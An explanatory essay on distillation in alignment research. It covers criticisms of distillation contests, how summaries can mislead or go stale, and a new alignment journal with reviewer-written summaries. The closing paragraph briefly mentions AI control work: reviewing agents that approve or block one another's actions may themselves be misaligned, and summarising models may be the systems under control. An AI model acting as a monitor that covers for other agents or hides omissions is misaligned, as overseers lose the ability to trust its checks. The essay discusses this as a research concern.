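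A later reviewer of *Call For Distillers* on LessWrong thought some of the resulting distillations were great but many were "kinda meh", and had begun to flinch at seeing "distillation" in a title. Students often write distillations to teach themselves a subject, which is good practice but leaves readers with more mediocre posts to sort through. Olah and Carter called this form of research debt noise. The reviewer pointed out that Wentworth had called for distillers, while contests mostly produce distillations.

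### What a summary can lose

Some people disliked the word "distillation" because it suggests boiling something down. A dense proof is already concentrated, and its readers need more words, examples and diagrams. Someone who takes the metaphor literally may remove the assumptions that made a result true.

Clear summaries might also settle terms too early. *The benefits of distillation in research* argues that shared definitions stop people talking past each other. But shared definitions are hard to change, as physicists found with the sign of the electron's charge. Alignment researchers still disagree about what their basic problem is, so newcomers who learn the field from a popular summary may mistake one side of an open argument for the accepted view. There is no good evidence on how often this happens. Publishing the criticisms alongside the explanation, as Chan, Lang and Jenner did, is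 a sensible precaution.

Summaries also go out of date. By late 2023, little more than a year after Larsen and Lifland's post, a new index of alignment research described most existing overviews of the field as too old to be useful guides.

Calling for distillers did not give them much standing either. One commenter had rewritten a chapter of a handbook on ageing in livelier language, with full credit to its author, but feared that academics would see such work as lazy or close to plagiarism. Wentworth noted that Xu had probably written distillations to move into research later, and expected this to be common. If so, the field will keep losing distillers as they become good. Wentworth also declined to offer bounties for distillations of his own work, partly to avoid the administration and partly because everyone else could judge them better. This is reasonable, but it leaves the cost with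 readers, who are hard to organise.

### A journal for alignment

In 2026, a group led by Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel founded a journal for alignment research, something the Alignment Forum's founders had decided against. The group announced it in *An alignment journal coming soon*. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Alignment Journal* that it opened to all submissions on 22 October. The group thinks forums give some papers close scrutiny but leave most without expert review, while machine learning conferences put too much weight on benchmark results.

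The journal's most relevant feature is a summary that a reviewer writes for each accepted paper. *An alignment journal features and policies* gives examples from an earlier conference, whose organisers offered one reviewer of each accepted paper $100 to write one. One example covers a paper by Abram Demski on when an agent would choose to change how it makes decisions. Demski's abstract refers to four earlier theories in a few sentences. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, first explains what a "fair" decision problem is: one that can penalise an agent only for its pattern of decisions. Herrmann then gives the main result in ordinary words, which is that in certain fair problems, an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself.

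Herrmann also warns that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that the proofs may disappoint anyone hoping for new mathematics. So this summary is clearer than the author's abstract and has more caveats. Writing it also takes little extra effort, because the reviewer has already done the work of understanding the paper. At an ordinary journal, most of that work serves only the decision to accept or reject. These summaries are meant to help readers decide whether a paper is worth reading, which Olah and Carter had found too hard.

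The founders learned from Distill's closing notice. They don't plan to support interactive diagrams because they think these take too much effort for a modest benefit, although they have considered a format based on Distill's design. They also pay reviewers. One proposed scale would pay $600 for a standard review of a 20-page paper delivered a week early, and $1,500 for an excellent one delivered two weeks early with a summary. Their plan didn't include paying editors, who could burn out as Distill's volunteers did.

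The journal's rules give explanation some of the standing that Wentworth's distillers lacked. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, a paper doesn't have to be strictly new, and the editors welcome "insightful translational and synthesis work". But they reject surveys without deep synthesis. Every paper must also be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, a standard that will be hard to meet with an introduction for beginners. The editors also reject reports of what someone found inside a model unless the paper makes a formal claim about what such findings can establish, so a paper reporting only that a neuron in GoogLeNet responds to fur would probably not qualify.

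It is too early to know whether the journal works. When submissions opened, the Alignment Journal site listed four papers under review, two of which had no reviewer yet. The paper with the most reviewers was a critical survey of methods for controlling superintelligent AI, so the editors may soon have to decide how deep a synthesis needs to be. Other groups may share the reviewing. The Unjournal arranges public evaluations of research, and in April 2026 its *Team Discussion* (2026) asked whether it should assess more technical AI safety work without duplicating the new journal's work.

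### Explanations written by AI

Alignment researchers have wanted AI's help with their literature for years. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* describes a 2022 project to find out which tools would speed up alignment research. That spring, people responding to Wentworth were asking when language models could write distillations. The Alignment Journal's founders intend to let authors and reviewers use AI freely but hold them responsible for the result. They have also considered giving reviewers a report from a specialised AI service, at $30 to $50 a paper.

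AI changes one of Wentworth's two jobs more than the other. A reader can now ask a model for another example or an easier version of a proof, which was much of an independent distiller's work. Deciding whether a disputed theory has a serious gap is harder, and a fluent summary can hide the gap from a reader who hasn't worked through the argument. A reviewer's signature is useful here only if the reviewer has checked the summary.

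Alignment researchers have a further reason to be careful with AI explanations of their work, because the systems writing them may be the ones they are trying to control. One of the four papers under review at the journal considers AI agents that approve or block each other's actions, and points out that the reviewing agents may be misaligned too. A model that summarises safety research has much less power than those agents, but a person relying on its summary still needs a way to check what it left out.
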